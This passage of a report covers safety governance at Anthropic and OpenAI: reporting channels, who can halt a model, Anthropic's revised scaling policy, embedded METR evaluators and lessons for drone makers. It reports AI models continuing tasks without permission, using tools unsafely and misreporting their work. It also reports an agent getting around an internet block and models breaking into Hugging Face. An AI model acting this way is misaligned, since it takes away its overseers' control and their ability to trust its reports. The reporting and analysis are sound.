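| Breach of the safety framework | Review, or an investigation if intentional | Investigation with written findings | Not published |
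| Board's role | A committee may receive concerns that Compliance escalates | Quarterly updates on all reports; a director can receive reports about the officer in charge | Not published |
| Reports to outside authorities | Allowed without notice | Protected, according to Anthropic's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute | Not published |
| Promises not to criticise the company | Withdrawn in 2024, except mutual ones | May not stop anyone from raising safety concerns | Lifelong ban for DeepMind researchers, reportedly under revision |

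A company may have a good unpublished policy, and publishing a policy doesn't mean the company follows it. The two published policies don't include figures on how many reports arrive or what comes of them, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the reporting channels work.

### Who can stop a model

Neither company's published policy lets an individual researcher stop a model's training or release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

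The board and the Trust have to approve the risk report themselves if Anthropic's case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger from models other companies already run. The Trust can also demand an outside review. The approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

Anthropic's sign-off process resembles risk acceptance in the military, but the military's signatories work for the customer, and users have a say in the worst risks. Anthropic's signatories work for the company that will earn money from the model, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no representative in the process.

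OpenAI's senior leaders make decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. In September 2024, the company said its board's safety committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the committee's concerns.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company had intended to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, where it would handle harder tasks with less human help. OpenAI acknowledged that it had shelved the model, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record.

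OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model continued a project without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

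The model had also become less "lazy" when a task was difficult. This improvement may be related to the fault, because a model that keeps trying is more useful but also more likely to try something the user never allowed. Jain described the choice as a trade-off.

OpenAI's decision was about the public release. The reports don't establish whether OpenAI's staff could keep using the model. Internal use matters because the models that broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July did so while OpenAI was testing them. The reports also mention no change to the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

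In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then imposed a wider halt, stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions. OpenAI said the model involved wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jain spoke for the decision to shelve the model, but the reports don't identify who made it or whether the board's committee took part. There is also no sign that safety staff had to fight for it. An agent that ignores its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, so the case is weak evidence of what the company would do about a dangerous model that customers loved. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference and publicly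 cited safety, whereas Google's official reason for leaving the Pentagon's drone-swarm challenge was only "resourcing".

OpenAI gave no new release date in September. It isn't clear whether the company has since repaired, replaced or abandoned the model.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The old version of Anthropic's framework defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each one required, as Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. If a model reached a level and Anthropic couldn't be sure it was safe, the company promised to stop training it. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

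Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards required at the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the strictest security standard was "currently not possible".

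Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

That could well be true, but a developer in a race can nearly always point to a competitor. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The promise applies only to models that could replace its entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. In all other cases Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to its executives.

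thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he gave it credit for admitting this openly before it had to break one. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later put the change on a list of reasons to doubt the company. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic something, including the delay of its Mythos model and the clash with the Pentagon, as thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts. A harsher view is that the old pledge never bound anyone, since the company could rewrite it whenever it became inconvenient. If so, Anthropic's staff lost less in February than it seemed, but they had also had less protection beforehand than they might have thought.

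The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon dispute when it explained the policy. The limits it was defending in that dispute were in its usage policy, which it kept.

Anthropic has slowed down since then, though no pledge required it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

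The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up time for safety, but not what happens when safety staff want a delay and the chief executive doesn't. A fixed rule would have helped safety staff in that situation. Earlier in November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary. It is unclear which part, or whether this influenced the delay.

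### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic's scheme began first, and on 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

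METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can insist on cutting narrow kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

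Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, which can't choose their examiners, the AI companies choose their own evaluators.

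METR's presence could help an Anthropic employee whose managers have ignored a warning, because the employee can now tell someone who doesn't work for the company and has the right to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. But the defence-contractor statute doesn't list METR as a recipient, and METR doesn't fit easily into California's general whistleblower law, so for now the employee would be relying mainly on Anthropic's goodwill.

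The other outside checks have made less visible progress. By mid-October, OpenAI had promised a similar scheme but had not announced that one was running. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that provides for independent evaluations, but it isn't clear that any have started. Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Amodei has called for a law that would require embedded evaluators and let regulators block the training or release of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable.

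### What a weapons maker could copy

AIWI's campaign for published policies targets frontier AI developers, so its findings can't be extended to Shield AI, Anduril, Palantir or Helsing. Weapons makers may well have internal channels that outsiders never see. American procurement rules have long required many larger contractors to have a code of conduct and a way to report misconduct internally. German law requires employers with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel. These rules are mostly about fraud and other lawbreaking, so a channel that satisfies them may not handle hazards well.

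A drone maker could adopt several of the frontier developers' practices now. It could let employees choose who receives a report, send any report about the head of safety to a director, promise an answer within 30 days, and give its board a quarterly list of all warnings. Its contracts could also state that no confidentiality obligation covers safety concerns, except for classified or export-controlled details. Anduril workers cited nondisclosure agreements when they asked WIRED for anonymity, and such a clause would have made it clearer what they could say.

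Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. A drone maker could similarly send the final version of each crash report to everyone who worked on the investigation. The people who wrote the draft would then notice if someone had changed the recorded cause without evidence, as Jacob Miller alleges happened at Shield AI.

Classified work makes internal warnings much harder to handle. If only 30 people have clearance for a program, the company can't circulate a report beyond them, and a detailed description of a hazard may be enough to identify an "anonymous" author. A commercial hotline can't accept secret information. Outside evaluators would need clearances from the government, which could also stop them from publishing. Even at Anthropic, METR's access excludes customer data, so METR presumably can't examine how the armed forces use Claude.

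Stopping work on a product can be harder for a company whose only customer is a government. OpenAI could shelve one model and go on selling others to millions of people. A company that owes the Navy a drone by a certain date may breach its contract by holding the aircraft back, and may lose its only buyer if it publishes a frank risk report. But that buyer is also an outsider with security clearances, access to the hazard log and the power to refuse a risk. Frontier developers mostly lack such an outsider. For a drone under contract, it makes more sense to send the warning to the official who has to sign off on the risk than to recruit an outside evaluator like METR. An outside evaluator fits better where a company is flying a prototype with its own money, since there may be no such official and the work is less likely to be secret.

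Physical testing needs faster decisions than any of these policies provide. When OpenAI's agent got onto the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. When a deckhand reaches towards a propeller, there is perhaps a second to prevent an injury. A reporting line with a 30-day deadline can help get the propeller redesigned, but during the landing someone on deck must be able to stop the engine without asking anyone.
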